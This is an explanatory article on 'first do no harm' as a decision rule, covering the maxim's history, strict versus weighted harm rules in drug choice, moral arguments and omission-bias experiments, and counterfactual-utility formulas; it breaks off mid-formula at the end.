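# "First do no harm" as a decision rule: refusing to make anyone worse off, and what counts as harm

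## What the principle says and where it comes from

"First do no harm" is a maxim of medical ethics that philosophers, economists and statisticians also treat as a general rule for choosing between options. Anyone who follows it refuses, or at least hesitates, to make a choice that leaves someone worse off, even when that choice gives better results overall. The main alternative is to choose the option with the best expected outcome, meaning the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities.

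"Do no harm" and maximizing the expected outcome can favor different treatments. For example, if 60 of 100 patients with the same illness would survive on the old drug and 70 would survive on a new one, a physician who goes by the expected outcome prescribes the new drug. Ten more people live, and as far as anyone can tell beforehand, each patient's chance of survival rises from 60% to 70%. But some of the 30 who die on the new drug would have lived on the old one. A physician who puts "do no harm" first has a reason to stay with the old drug, because switching would kill those patients, and saving others may not make up for that.

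### Four groups of patients

Statisticians describe such a choice with potential outcomes, the results that one person would have under each available option. Each patient here has two potential outcomes, life or death on the old drug and life or death on the new one. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) starts from this kind of choice, between a standard drug and an experimental one, and from the difficulty that a physician can observe only one of the two outcomes because each patient takes only one of the drugs.

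Each patient would either live or die on each drug, which makes four groups. Some patients would live on either drug, and some would die on either. The saved group would live only on the new drug, and the killed group would live only on the old. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, call a treatment "useful" for the saved group and "harmful" for the killed group. The survival figures of 60 and 70 do not determine the size of each group, and the following two divisions of the 100 patients both fit them.

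| Group | On the old drug | On the new drug | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always survive | Live | Live | 40 | 60 |
| Saved | Die | Live | 30 | 10 |
| Killed | Live | Die | 20 | 0 |
| Never survive | Die | Die | 10 | 30 |

In division A, 40 patients would survive on either drug, 20 only on the old drug, and 30 only on the new one. In division B, 60 would survive on either drug, none only on the old drug, and 10 only on the new one. Both divisions give the same totals: 60 patients survive on the old drug and 70 on the new.

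The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between the two options, here ten percentage points of survival. Kowalski (2019), in *Counting Defiers*, writes it as the number saved minus the number killed, divided by the number of patients. It is the same in division A, (30 − 20)/100, as in division B, (10 − 0)/100, so a physician who knows only the average effect cannot tell whether the new drug kills twenty people or nobody.

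If physicians could tell the groups apart, they would face no dilemma. In division A, they would give the new drug to the 30 patients it saves and the old drug to the 20 the new one would kill, and 90 of the 100 would live. Koch and colleagues call this an oracle policy. Real physicians can't carry it out, so they have to choose one drug for everybody or, at best, one drug for each set of patients who look alike.

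### A strict rule and a weighted rule

Whether someone is "worse off" depends on the baseline, which is the option or state used to measure each person's gain or loss. In medicine it is often the treatment now in use, here the old drug. The baseline matters a good deal. If the new drug had been in use for years, it would be the baseline, and a proposal to go back to the old one would kill 30 people and save 20 in division A.

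The strict rule forbids any choice that leaves anyone worse off than the baseline, however much others gain. In division A the physician must keep the old drug, and would have to keep it even if the new one saved 99 patients and killed one. In division B the rule allows the switch because it leaves nobody worse off.

Most of the statistical work concerns a milder, weighted rule. It lets a physician do harm, but counts each harm *w* times as heavily as a benefit of the same size, where the harm weight *w* is greater than 1. In Division A, the new drug saves 30 patients and kills 20, so the physician switches to it if *w* is below 1.5 and stays with the old drug if *w* is above 1.5. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Starting Small*, count a benefit as half a harm, so *w* is 2. The 20 deaths then weigh as much as 40 rescues, more than the 30 the new drug achieves, and the physician keeps the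 patients on the old drug.

At *w* = 1, each death cancels one rescue, so the physician again chooses the best expected outcome. As *w* grows without bound, the weighted rule turns into the strict one. Kowalski illustrates both rules with a drug regulator's policy. The regulator uses a harm weight of 5 if it approves a drug only when the drug kills no more than one person for every five it saves. It applies the strict rule if it rejects any drug known to kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

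### Hippocrates, Sydenham and the Latin motto

Statisticians who propose giving harm more weight than benefit often present this as the Hippocratic principle expressed in terms of utility. Ben-Michael and colleagues take the principle to imply that causing the death of a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved a life. The ancient texts support this reading less than one might expect.

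The phrase "first do no harm" does not occur in the Hippocratic Oath. Physicians who take the Oath do promise to use diet to benefit patients and to do them no harm or injustice, but *Hippocrates in Quotes*, a chapter of Helen King's book *Hippocrates Now*, traces the closest wording to *Epidemics* I, another treatise attributed to Hippocrates. It gives physicians two aims in treating disease, with help first: "to help, or at least to do no harm". Harvard Health's *First, do no harm* finds no clear priority for avoiding harm in either text. An editor's note to LeCroy's letter in *Letters to the Editor* cites the bioethicist Albert Jonsen for a similar point, that nothing in the Greek corresponds to the Latin *primum*, "first" or "above all".

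Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman world, wrote a commentary on the passage and admitted that he had at first thought it unworthy of Hippocrates. He changed his mind after watching other doctors bleed patients, or give them drugs and wine, at the wrong time. On that reading, the sentence is a warning against careless treatment and has little to do with sacrificing one patient to save another.

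The Latin motto *primum non nocere* came much later. In 2005 the pharmacologist Cedric Smith traced it to an 1860 book by Thomas Inman, who credited it to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Smith could not find the phrase in Sydenham's writings, so the attribution depends on Inman's claim. In *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, Aronson reprints Inman's passage, where the Latin is "Primum est ut non nocere", and finds the familiar form in an 1879 paper by the surgeon Lewis Stimson.

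Smith's date also turned out to be wrong. For the essay *Do no harm*, Thomas Morris searched a larger collection of digitised books and found the motto in an 1814 treatise by Alexis Boyer, Napoleon's household surgeon, who used it to warn against operating on cataracts too early. Morris also found a very similar line in Lactantius, an early fourth-century Christian author, who wrote that the first thing is to do no harm and the next is to do good. Some doctors of the 1830s quoted both halves. Lactantius's line is the oldest known version to put avoiding harm first, but he was writing about justice, not medicine.

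None of this counts against the rule itself, but it does mean that nobody can cite Hippocrates as an authority for the word "first", let alone for a particular value of *w*. In the blog post *The Application Matters*, Jonas Mikhaeil, a statistician at Columbia University, goes further and doubts that the Hippocratic sentence is about optimal decisions at all. Mikhaeil places it in a professional ethic in which one physician owes respect to one patient and refuses to harm that patient's health even for some wider good. That may well be right about the ancient text, but a hospital that can stock only one of the two drugs still has to decide how to count the people each would kill, and it cannot work that out from an account of the physician's character.

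### Lasagna's objection

Louis Lasagna, an American physician who took part in the twentieth-century rethinking of the Oath, thought the maxim a bad guide if doctors took it literally. In a passage that Mikhaeil quotes by way of Smith, Lasagna wrote that only inert remedies are certain to do no harm, so a physician who strictly obeyed the maxim would deny everyone important therapy. Lasagna thought it more reasonable to ask doctors to balance the potential gains against the possible harm. Harvard Health notes that a literal reading would rule out surgery, blood tests, which hurt and bruise, and perhaps mammograms, which can lead to a biopsy of a harmless lump. Stimson, who anticipated the difficulty in 1879, insisted that the maxim "is not intended to reduce us to the rank of simple spectators" and took it as a spur to better diagnosis and more skilful treatment.

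How far Lasagna's objection counts against the strict rule depends on who is harmed. The rule compares how a person fares overall with how the same person would have fared under the baseline. By this measure, a bruise from a useful blood test does not leave the patient worse off, and neither does a scar from a life-saving operation, so part of the objection does not apply.

Suppose an antibiotic saves thousands of people and kills one through an allergy that no test could have revealed. Under the strict rule, nobody may have the drug. The rule would also forbid many other effective treatments, because the people they help and the people they harm are often different, and nobody can tell in advance who will be in which group.

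The weighted rule is compatible with Lasagna's advice, since applying it means balancing gains against harms. But the advice doesn't specify how much gain justifies a given harm. A doctor who weighs one death equally against one rescue is following it, as is one who requires five rescues for each death.

### Three separate disputes

People who argue about "do no harm" are often arguing about different things, and some want to know why anyone would accept the rule at all. If the physician keeps the old drug, ten more patients in every hundred die, and a defender of that choice has to explain why it is not simply worse. Ben-Michael and colleagues begin from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and onto one. If killing is worse than letting die, the patients a new drug kills may matter more than the patients the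 old drug fails to save. A commenter under Mikhaeil's post saw no such asymmetry, because a physician can do harm by acting or by failing to act and is responsible for the decision either way.

Others disagree about what harm is. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, define counterfactual harm as a patient doing worse with a treatment than the same patient would have done without it, a definition that includes the killed group. They doubt that this is harm in the Hippocratic sense. Medical ethicists identify "first, do no harm" with a duty of non-maleficence, and if that duty means upholding a due standard of care, a doctor can fully satisfy it even when a patient in the killed group dies from the treatment.

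That group exists only if there is already a fact about how each patient would fare on each drug. Suppose instead that every patient has a 40% risk of death on the old drug and a 30% risk on the new one, and that nothing about the patient determines the outcome. The death rates are the same as before, but switching now lowers everyone's risk. Judged by risk, nobody is worse off, so even the strict rule permits the new drug. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, show the same reversal with a choice between two revolvers.

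Keeping to the rule sometimes gives a worse result. Gelman and Mikhaeil call the rule's recommendation in their own example nonsensical, but they accept that a principle of doing no harm could be valuable enough to justify some objectively bad decisions, much as people enforce an unjust verdict to live under "a government of laws, not of men". Koch and colleagues defend the rule against a different complaint, that it is incoherent. They prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if they are stated over all of a person's potential outcomes and not just the one that happens. Their proof doesn't address the worse results, because a physician who follows a coherent rule can still lose ten more patients in every hundred than they would by breaking it.

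## The moral case for refusing to trade one person's loss for another's gain

People who defend keeping the old drug, despite the extra deaths, usually begin by pointing out that the patients who gain from a switch are not the ones who lose by it. In division A, none of the 20 patients whom the new drug kills benefits from the 30 rescues. Moral philosophers have built several arguments on this fact, and some apply to the drug case much better than others.

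### Separate persons and side constraints

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued against utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one with the best total consequences for everyone affected.

Nozick's argument starts with trade-offs within one life. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which is reasonable because the same person feels the pain and enjoys the relief. Utilitarians treat a society as though it could make the same trade, accepting a loss to one member for larger gains to others. Nozick objected that no larger being exists who both bears the loss and enjoys the gain. Using a person in this way, he wrote, ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has" (quoted in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, an early review in Reason). John Rawls, whose theory of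 justice Nozick rejected, had also accused utilitarians of overlooking the distinction between persons. The philosopher Eric Mack examines the two responses together.

The separateness of persons does not by itself prohibit trading one person's loss for another's gain, so Nozick added the Kantian principle that individuals are ends and not merely means. He argued that persons have this status because they can shape their lives by an overall plan, and doing so gives those lives meaning. Essential Scholars (2022), in a guide to Nozick's book, interprets his constraints as protecting this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that rights of this kind exist before any government does and limit what individuals and institutions may do.

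Nozick concluded that rights are side constraints, meaning limits on how a person may pursue any goal, rather than goals to promote. Pomona College's *PHILOSOPHY 33*, a set of lecture notes, illustrates the difference with a sheriff who can save ten innocent people only by executing an innocent man. If the sheriff's goal were to minimize the number of innocent people killed, he would execute the man, but a side constraint against killing forbids it. He faces no conflict of duties, because no equally strict constraint requires him to stop other people from killing.

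But each of the ten people also has only one life, and each loses it if the sheriff does nothing. Separateness gives a reason to doubt that adding up gains and losses captures everything that matters morally, but it doesn't by itself explain why one person's loss should matter more than another's. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* may also draw a stronger conclusion than its premises allow. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticizes Nozick for an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons supports the strict rule only if it rules out trade-offs entirely. If it counts against them only to some extent, it supports a weighted rule with *w* above 1.

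The Kantian part of the argument also fits the sheriff better than the physician. The sheriff needs the innocent man to die, since otherwise the ten will die. The physician doesn't need the 20 patients killed by the new drug to die, because the other 30 would recover even if all 20 tolerated it. Those 20 deaths are a side effect, and a ban on using people as means does not obviously cover side effects.

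### Doing harm and allowing harm

A second argument is that a physician who switches to the new drug kills one group, whereas a physician who keeps the old drug only lets the other group die. Philippa Foot, the British philosopher who devised the trolley problem, defended the moral difference between killing and letting die with a pair of rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide has to leave a single person elsewhere to die. In the other, the driver can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, yet most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Foot argued that this is because people's right not to be interfered with is stronger than their right to be helped.

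According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if doing harm were no worse than allowing it, there would be no moral objection to active euthanasia wherever passive euthanasia is permissible, or to bombing civilians when that would minimize the total number of deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry at the failure to prevent millions of children from dying of malnutrition and disease. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it.

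The weighted rule must give extra weight to the deaths a physician causes by acting, but not to the rescues. If both were weighted by the same factor, the factors would cancel, and the physician would be back to comparing 30 rescues with 20 deaths. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite an argument by Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that doing good lacks the special moral significance of doing harm, which would justify weighting only the deaths.

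Even so, the argument doesn't determine how large *w* should be. Many of its defenders claim only that killing one innocent person is harder to justify than letting one die, and leave open whether it is harder to justify than letting five die. Someone who makes only the first claim could consistently set *w* at 1.2, which is too low to stop the physician from switching in division A.

Some philosophers deny that the distinction between acts and omissions matters at all. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) summarizes the argument of Jonathan Bennett, who looked for what separates the two and found nothing of moral importance. One difference he proposed is the number of bodily movements that lead to the result. Someone could make another person eat harmful food by only a few movements, but could fail to prevent it by a great many. The number of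 ways to bring about a result seems irrelevant to whether doing so is wrong.

The drug example raises a separate difficulty. A patient in the killed group may die because the new drug poisons them or because it fails to control a disease that the old drug would have controlled. Poisoning a patient is plainly doing harm, but a patient who dies of the disease looks more like someone the physician failed to help. Both patients would live on the old drug and die on the new one, so a rule based only on potential outcomes counts both as killed. The moral distinction between harming and failing to help supports this only for the patients whom the drug poisons, unless every patient has a claim to the old drug as a baseline.

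### Consent

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful injury permissible. A surgeon may open the abdomen of a patient who has agreed to it, but a stranger who did so without permission would commit a serious crime, however good the result. One argument for the rule is that each person has authority over what happens to their own body. On this view, harming someone without their consent overrides that authority, and benefits to somebody else do not restore it. None of the 20 patients in the killed group has agreed to die so that 30 others can live.

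They may well have agreed to take the risk, though. Before treatment nobody knows who belongs to which group, and the new drug offers every patient the better chance of survival. If a physician explained this, most patients would probably choose the new drug. Surgery depends on the same kind of agreement, in which patients accept a risk without agreeing to the bad outcome itself. If a patient accepts an operation with a 1% risk of death and then dies, the outcome is terrible, but the patient has not necessarily been wronged.

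The appeal to consent therefore tends to favor the switch when a physician can ask patients individually. It is a stronger objection when officials decide for everyone, as with a compulsory vaccine. It also matters when somebody knows more than the patient does. If a test shows that a patient is allergic to the new drug, that patient's acceptance of an average risk does not permit the physician to prescribe it.

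### Compensation

Economists have two ways to judge a change that helps some people and hurts others. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Few large policies qualify. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually do so. Cost-benefit analysis, which adds up gains and losses in money, rests on the Kaldor-Hicks test.

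The psychologist Jonathan Baron illustrates the difference in his 1996 chapter *Do no harm*. In his example, a trade agreement would eliminate the jobs of 10,000 people and save the jobs of 11,000 others. If each job is worth $40,000 to its holder, the winners gain $440 million and the losers lose $400 million, so the agreement passes the Kaldor-Hicks test by $40 million. It is not a Pareto improvement, because 10,000 people are each $40,000 worse off.

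Now suppose the government collects $410 million from the winners and gives each loser $41,000. Every loser is then $1,000 better off than without the agreement, the winners keep $30 million between them, and the change is a Pareto improvement. The strict rule permits the agreement only with the payment. Someone who holds that rule would say that the winners' ability to pay is irrelevant to a person who has lost a job and received nothing.

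Hicks defended the test even when losers are not compensated. He argued that if a government applies it to many decisions over many years, someone who loses from one policy will probably gain from others, and nearly everyone may end up ahead. This is plausible for modest changes in income, but it doesn't apply to a patient whom the new drug kills, because that patient cannot benefit from later decisions.

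The hospital also cannot pay patients who have died. It could compensate their families, but it would not know which ones to pay. Among the 30 patients who die on the new drug in division A, nobody can tell the 20 it kills from the 10 who would have died on either drug. The hospital can only offer the patients who will be killed a benefit beforehand, and the new drug already provides one. Each patient takes a 20% chance of being killed by the drug in return for a 30% chance of being saved by it. Whether that counts as compensation depends on whether gains and losses should be judged *ex ante*, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or *ex post*, by how each person ends up.

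### The people left unsaved

In the Pomona College lecture notes, the utilitarian replies to the sheriff that the ten people left to die are innocent too. The choice between one innocent death and ten is terrible, the utilitarian says, but it should be made by counting the deaths. Similar cases occur outside philosophy. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) mentions an argument that governments should not seed hurricanes to weaken them, even if seeding would reduce the total damage, because a seeded hurricane would hurt different people and the officials who ordered the seeding would be responsible for that harm.

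A defender of the rule can accept that the people in the hurricane's original path have claims but deny that these are as strong as the claims of the people in the new path. On Foot's view, the first group has a claim to help, while the second has a claim against interference. This answers the charge that the rule ignores the unsaved, but it depends entirely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The separateness of persons and the lack of consent cannot replace that distinction, because the unsaved are also separate persons who never consented to their losses.

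Another problem for the strict rule is that it requires a physician to reject a drug that saves 99 patients and kills one. Most philosophers who believe in constraints find that hard to accept, and Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when respecting them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror". One solution is a threshold, so that the constraint holds only until the good at stake is large enough. The weighted rule is a simple version, in which the threshold rises in proportion to the harm. None of the arguments so far supplies a number, so they can't show why the threshold should be five rescues for each death rather than four or six. The value of *w* is therefore a further choice, but it doesn't follow that *w* is 1. A value of 1 also needs defending against anyone who thinks Foot's second driver does wrong.

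### Forbidding a harm that would prevent more harms

The sheriff's case is more puzzling if a mob will murder the ten people than if they will die by accident. If murdering an innocent person is so bad that the sheriff may not do it even to save lives, it seems odd that he may not commit one murder to prevent ten. Someone who objected to murder above all else would surely want as few murders as possible. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories that forbid some acts for reasons other than their results.

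One reply is that the constraint governs only what each person does himself. It requires the sheriff to commit no murders, but it doesn't require him to minimize the number of murders in the world. Promises work somewhat like this. A person who has promised to visit a friend may not break that promise simply because doing so would lead two strangers to keep theirs.

Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, gives a different reply, based on the status of the victim. If morality permitted the sheriff to kill one person to prevent ten murders, others could permissibly sacrifice anyone for such a purpose. If morality forbids it, everyone is inviolable in this respect, including the ten whom the mob then murders. The mob violates their status but doesn't remove it. Critics have answered that people might equally value being someone whom others must save, a status the ten lack if the sheriff may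 not kill the one. It is also unclear how the appeal of a status could show that people have it.

The first reply does not solve a medical version of the puzzle. Suppose the current drug causes a fatal reaction in five patients per thousand, and a new drug causes a different fatal reaction in one patient per thousand, who would have tolerated the old one. The physician causes deaths with either drug. If the old drug is the baseline, the strict rule forbids the switch because one patient per thousand would be worse off, so the physician goes on causing five deaths to avoid causing one. A physician's wish to avoid killing cannot justify this, and the five have the same kind of claim against interference as the one. The strict rule is harder to defend here than Nozick's constraint, which would treat all six patients alike.

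### The charge that the intuition is a bias

Most of these arguments rely on a judgment about a case, such as Foot's second rescue. Baron and several colleagues have argued that such judgments are untrustworthy because of omission bias, a tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from failing to act. Spranca and colleagues compare it to a student's mistake of applying the formula for the area of a parallelogram, base times height, to a trapezoid. A rule against harmful acts works well in most situations because such acts usually involve worse intentions than harmful omissions, but people also apply the rule where the intentions are the same.

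In their first experiment, 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about John, a club tennis player who is about to play the professional Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In some endings John recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it himself while John says nothing. The students rated John's immorality on a 100-point scale. Of the 57, 37 (65%) rated the silence as less bad than the recommendation, and only one rated it worse. For a second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent, the figure was 68%. Among the students who drew a distinction, the average gap was 28 points.

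The students may have taken John's silence as a sign of weaker intent. In a second experiment, John is just about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 students who judged his intentions equal in both endings, 10 still thought recommending the dressing was worse than staying silent, and none thought the reverse. A much smaller share of people drew the distinction than in the first experiment, but the researchers had also changed other features of the question.

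A later experiment in the series comes closer to the physician's choice. An infection has a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage, and a procedure that prevents this has a 15% chance of causing such damage itself. Forty-eight people rated both options from the position of a physician, a patient and a public health official, then rated them again with the two risks reversed. Overall, doing nothing scored 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. But only 13% of comparisons favored doing nothing when it was riskier, and 2% favored treatment when treatment was riskier. When answering as physicians, participants gave the safer procedure an average of 53 and the riskier inaction −38. Most participants disliked causing harm but would not accept a higher risk to avoid it.

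### Vaccines and hidden victims

Reluctance was more common when the harm was death. Ritov and Baron (2012), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, a reprint of their 1990 study, asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would fully prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who wanted only to minimize the risk of death would accept any rate below 10. Baron and Ritov report that most answers were well below 9, and that the average among the reluctant participants was about 5. Some would accept no vaccine deaths at all.

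In terms of the weighted rule, someone who accepts at most 5 vaccine deaths for every 10 deaths prevented is using a harm weight of about 2, the value Christy and Kowalski chose for their own analysis. Accepting no vaccine deaths amounts to following the strict rule.

Two variations show what participants were responding to. When the researchers said that the children whom the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu anyway, most of the reluctance disappeared. Baron and Ritov suggest that people had been treating vaccine deaths and flu deaths as separate dimensions, and that this instruction led them to see only one. But a careful follower of the strict rule would also accept the vaccine in that version, since it leaves nobody worse off. In the other variation, which is more awkward for the rule's defenders, reluctance grew when the vaccine's victims belonged to a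 "risk group", even though the overall probability of death was unchanged and no test could identify the group's members.

In one scenario from *Blind justice* (Baron, 1995), also described in *Do no harm*, participants imagined ruling a small island with equal numbers of bean growers and wheat growers. They had to accept or refuse the final offer of the island's only trading partner. Most refused offers that would lower one group's income by more than a small amount, even if the other group would gain far more. The same people agreed that the loss would affect the losers less than the gain would affect the winners.

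Other scenarios in *Blind justice* concerned AIDS treatments and a vaccine. Some participants would not lower the cure rate in one group of patients to raise it by more in another, even when nobody could know who belonged to which group. From each patient's point of view, the change raised the chance of a cure. Participants resisted a vaccine for the same reason, and liked it better when it affected both groups equally, although the overall improvement was no greater.

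### How well the findings hold up

*Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, by Connolly and Reb, challenged the interpretation of the vaccine studies, and other early critics suspected that the effect appeared only when participants saw both versions of a story side by side. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested the second possibility in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. They repeated the tennis and witness stories with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version of each story. Participants still judged the harmful act as more immoral, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. They also saw more intention behind the act, so some of that difference may reflect a reasonable guess about what John wanted.

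*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman, then combined 21 samples from 13 articles. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. There were some signs that journals had favored positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. It was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This difference matters because "do no harm" is a rule for making decisions, and a person can blame a harmful act more than a harmful omission and still choose the option with fewer deaths.

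Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, replicated a related finding that people judge harm less severely when it is a by-product of an action than when the action causes it directly. The effect was about 0.46 standard deviations in their two samples, smaller than the 0.70 in the original study. In the physician's case, the deaths are by-products of a decision to save others, so we would expect people to judge the physician more leniently than the sheriff.

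People's reluctance also changes when they can't avoid doing some harm. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, asked one group of participants whether they would end life support for a dying child to save $60,000 for cancer research, and 28.6% agreed. Another group had to choose between ending it for one child, saving $800, and ending it for two, saving $50,000, and 69.9% chose two. Ending life support for the second child saved only an extra $49,200, less than the $60,000 offered to the first group, yet far more people accepted the trade. No fixed harm weight can explain this pattern, because a person who refuses $60,000 for one life should also refuse $49,200 for one more. Many participants seem to have wanted above all to do no harm at all, and to have turned to the benefits once that was impossible.

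### From what people judge to what is right

None of these experiments could show by itself that people are making a mistake. Spranca and colleagues define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from achieving their goals, including altruistic ones. By that definition, refusing a vaccine that would save more children than it kills is a bias if the goal is the best outcome for everyone, but the refusal may achieve a goal that includes not killing anyone. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, acknowledge that "first, do no harm" is itself a moral rule and that anyone who applied it consistently would appear biased against action. The judgment that such a person is mistaken comes from utilitarianism, and the data fit either view.

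In *Do no harm*, Baron tries to supply the missing argument. He takes morality to be the advice people have reason to give one another, and claims that others have reason to follow advice only when it serves their interests or their altruism. A vaccine that lowers the death rate serves both. An official who blocks it out of a personal aversion to causing harm imposes that aversion on people who will die without the vaccine. The argument applies directly to a physician who keeps the old drug against patients' wishes. It is less persuasive when patients themselves care whether a doctor's act or an illness kills them. Baron sets aside such preferences about other people's conduct because they are the intuitions in dispute, but a defender of constraints has no reason to agree to that.

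People who act against their own view of the total consequences are also not necessarily making a mistake. In *Norms against voting for coerced reform* (Baron and Jurney, 1993), 39% of participants said they would vote for a 100% tax on gasoline to slow global warming. Of the rest, 48% thought the tax would do more good than harm. Within that 48%, 75% said the tax would harm some people and 85% said it was unfair. Someone who believes in side constraints expects to turn down some beneficial policies, so these voters may have been consistent.

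Evidence that the judgments are unstable is a stronger objection. Baron reports that most of the reluctance to vaccinate disappeared when researchers asked participants to consider what the people affected would want. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes experiments in which the same person ranked treatments differently depending on the form of the question. Participants relied on effectiveness when they had to match two treatments numerically, but gave more weight to patients' suffering when they chose between treatments or rated them. If a moral judgment depends on such details, it is weak evidence for any rule, and even weaker evidence for a particular value of *w*. However, we cannot infer from the instability which of the conflicting answers is right, and judgments that favor the best total outcome are open to the same doubt.

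The hidden groups in *Blind justice* are the hardest result for a defender of the rule to explain, because the moral arguments for refusing are much weaker there. Every patient could reasonably consent to the change, since it improves every patient's chances, and nobody singles out a victim or uses one person's death to save another. Anyone who still thinks the refusal was right must believe that it matters who would have lived under the other option, even if no one, including the victims and their families, could ever find out.

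## How the principle is written as a formula

A standard utility depends only on the choice and the outcome that happens, so it gives the same score to every patient who dies on the new drug. But, as Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, the drug harmed some of these patients, who would have lived under the other option, and was useless to the rest, who would have died anyway. A decision-maker who cares about this difference needs a score that also depends on what would have happened under the option not chosen.

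A counterfactual utility can distinguish the two kinds of death because it also depends on what would have happened under the option not chosen. Koch and colleagues write a standard utility as *u*(*d*; *y*<sub>d</sub>), where *d* is the chosen option and *y*<sub>d</sub> is its outcome. They write a counterfactual utility as *ũ*(*d*; *y*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub>), where *y*<sub>0</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> are the patient's outcomes on the old drug and the new one.

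### Scoring the four groups

Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, gives the weighted rule in its simplest form. Switching to the new drug scores +1 for a patient in the saved group and −*w* for a patient in the killed group. It scores 0 for patients who would live on either drug or die on either, because the switch doesn't change their outcome. Multiplying each score by that group's share of the population and adding the results gives the average score:

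average score = P(saved) − *w* × P(killed)

The physician switches if this is above zero, which means that P(saved) must exceed *w* times P(killed).

Only the ratio of the two scores affects the decision. For a harm weight of 2, Gelman and Mikhaeil use +0.5 for a patient saved and −1 for a patient killed, while Mikhaeil's later blog post uses +1 and −2. Christy and Kowalski, who use the same weight, apply their method to a trial of high-dose vitamin C in 28 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their best guess is that the vitamin was efficacious for 21 patients and unsafe for the other 7. That is a ratio of 3 to 1, so on those numbers a physician with a harm weight of 2 would give the vitamin and one with a weight above 3 would not.

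The average effect is P(saved) − P(killed), so the same score can take another form:

average score = average effect − (*w* − 1) × P(killed)

The weighted rule therefore starts from the average effect and subtracts a penalty for each person killed. When *w* is 1, the penalty is zero and only the average effect remains. The penalty is also zero when the new drug kills nobody. In that case the weighted rule, the strict rule and the ordinary comparison of survival rates all lead to the same choice.

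If the drug kills someone, the penalty grows with *w*, and the physician keeps the old drug once *w* exceeds P(saved)/P(killed). The strict rule is therefore the limit of the weighted rule as *w* grows, but no finite weight reproduces it for every possible drug. For example, a physician with a harm weight of 1,000 would still accept a drug that saved 2,000 people and killed one.

### Three overlaps with the same survival rates

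Suppose again that 60 of 100 patients would survive on the old drug and 70 on the new one, and that the physician uses a harm weight of 2. The choice depends on how much the two groups of survivors overlap.

| Overlap | Always survive | Saved | Killed | Never survive | Score at *w* = 1 | Score at *w* = 2 | Choice at *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody killed | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 | Switch |
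| Independent outcomes | 42 | 28 | 18 | 12 | 10 | −8 | Stay |
| As many killed as possible | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 10 | −20 | Stay |

The first row is division B again, where the switch kills nobody. If the outcomes are independent, knowing a patient's outcome on one drug doesn't help predict their outcome on the other. The new drug then saves 28 of the 40 patients who would die on the old drug (70%) and kills 18 of the 60 who would live on the old drug (30%). The score is 28 − 2 × 18 = −8, so the physician stays with the old drug. In the last row, all 30 patients who die on the new drug would have lived on the old one, and the score falls to 40 − 2 × 30 = −20.

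The average gain is ten patients in every row. At a weight of 2, the physician switches only if the new drug kills fewer than ten people per hundred. The new drug cannot kill more than 30, because only 30 patients die on it. A physician whose weight is below 4/3 would therefore switch regardless of the overlap. At any higher weight, the physician needs some information about the overlap, which is hard to estimate because nobody takes both drugs.

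*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) describes a case from Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a treatment has the same average effect for men and women, but is safe for women and harms some men. A physician who looks only at average effects has no reason to distinguish between the sexes. Under the weighted rule, the physician would treat the women and, if *w* is high enough, not the men.

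### Separate values for gain, loss and cost

Ben-Michael and colleagues cite Bordley (2009) for the idea of counting harm from a new drug as a greater loss than a failure to save. Their own version gives the two sides separate values. Treating a patient in the saved group gains *u*<sub>g</sub>, treating a patient in the killed group loses *u*<sub>l</sub>, and treating anyone at all costs *c*. The harm weight is therefore *u*<sub>l</sub>/*u*<sub>g</sub>, and the physician should treat when

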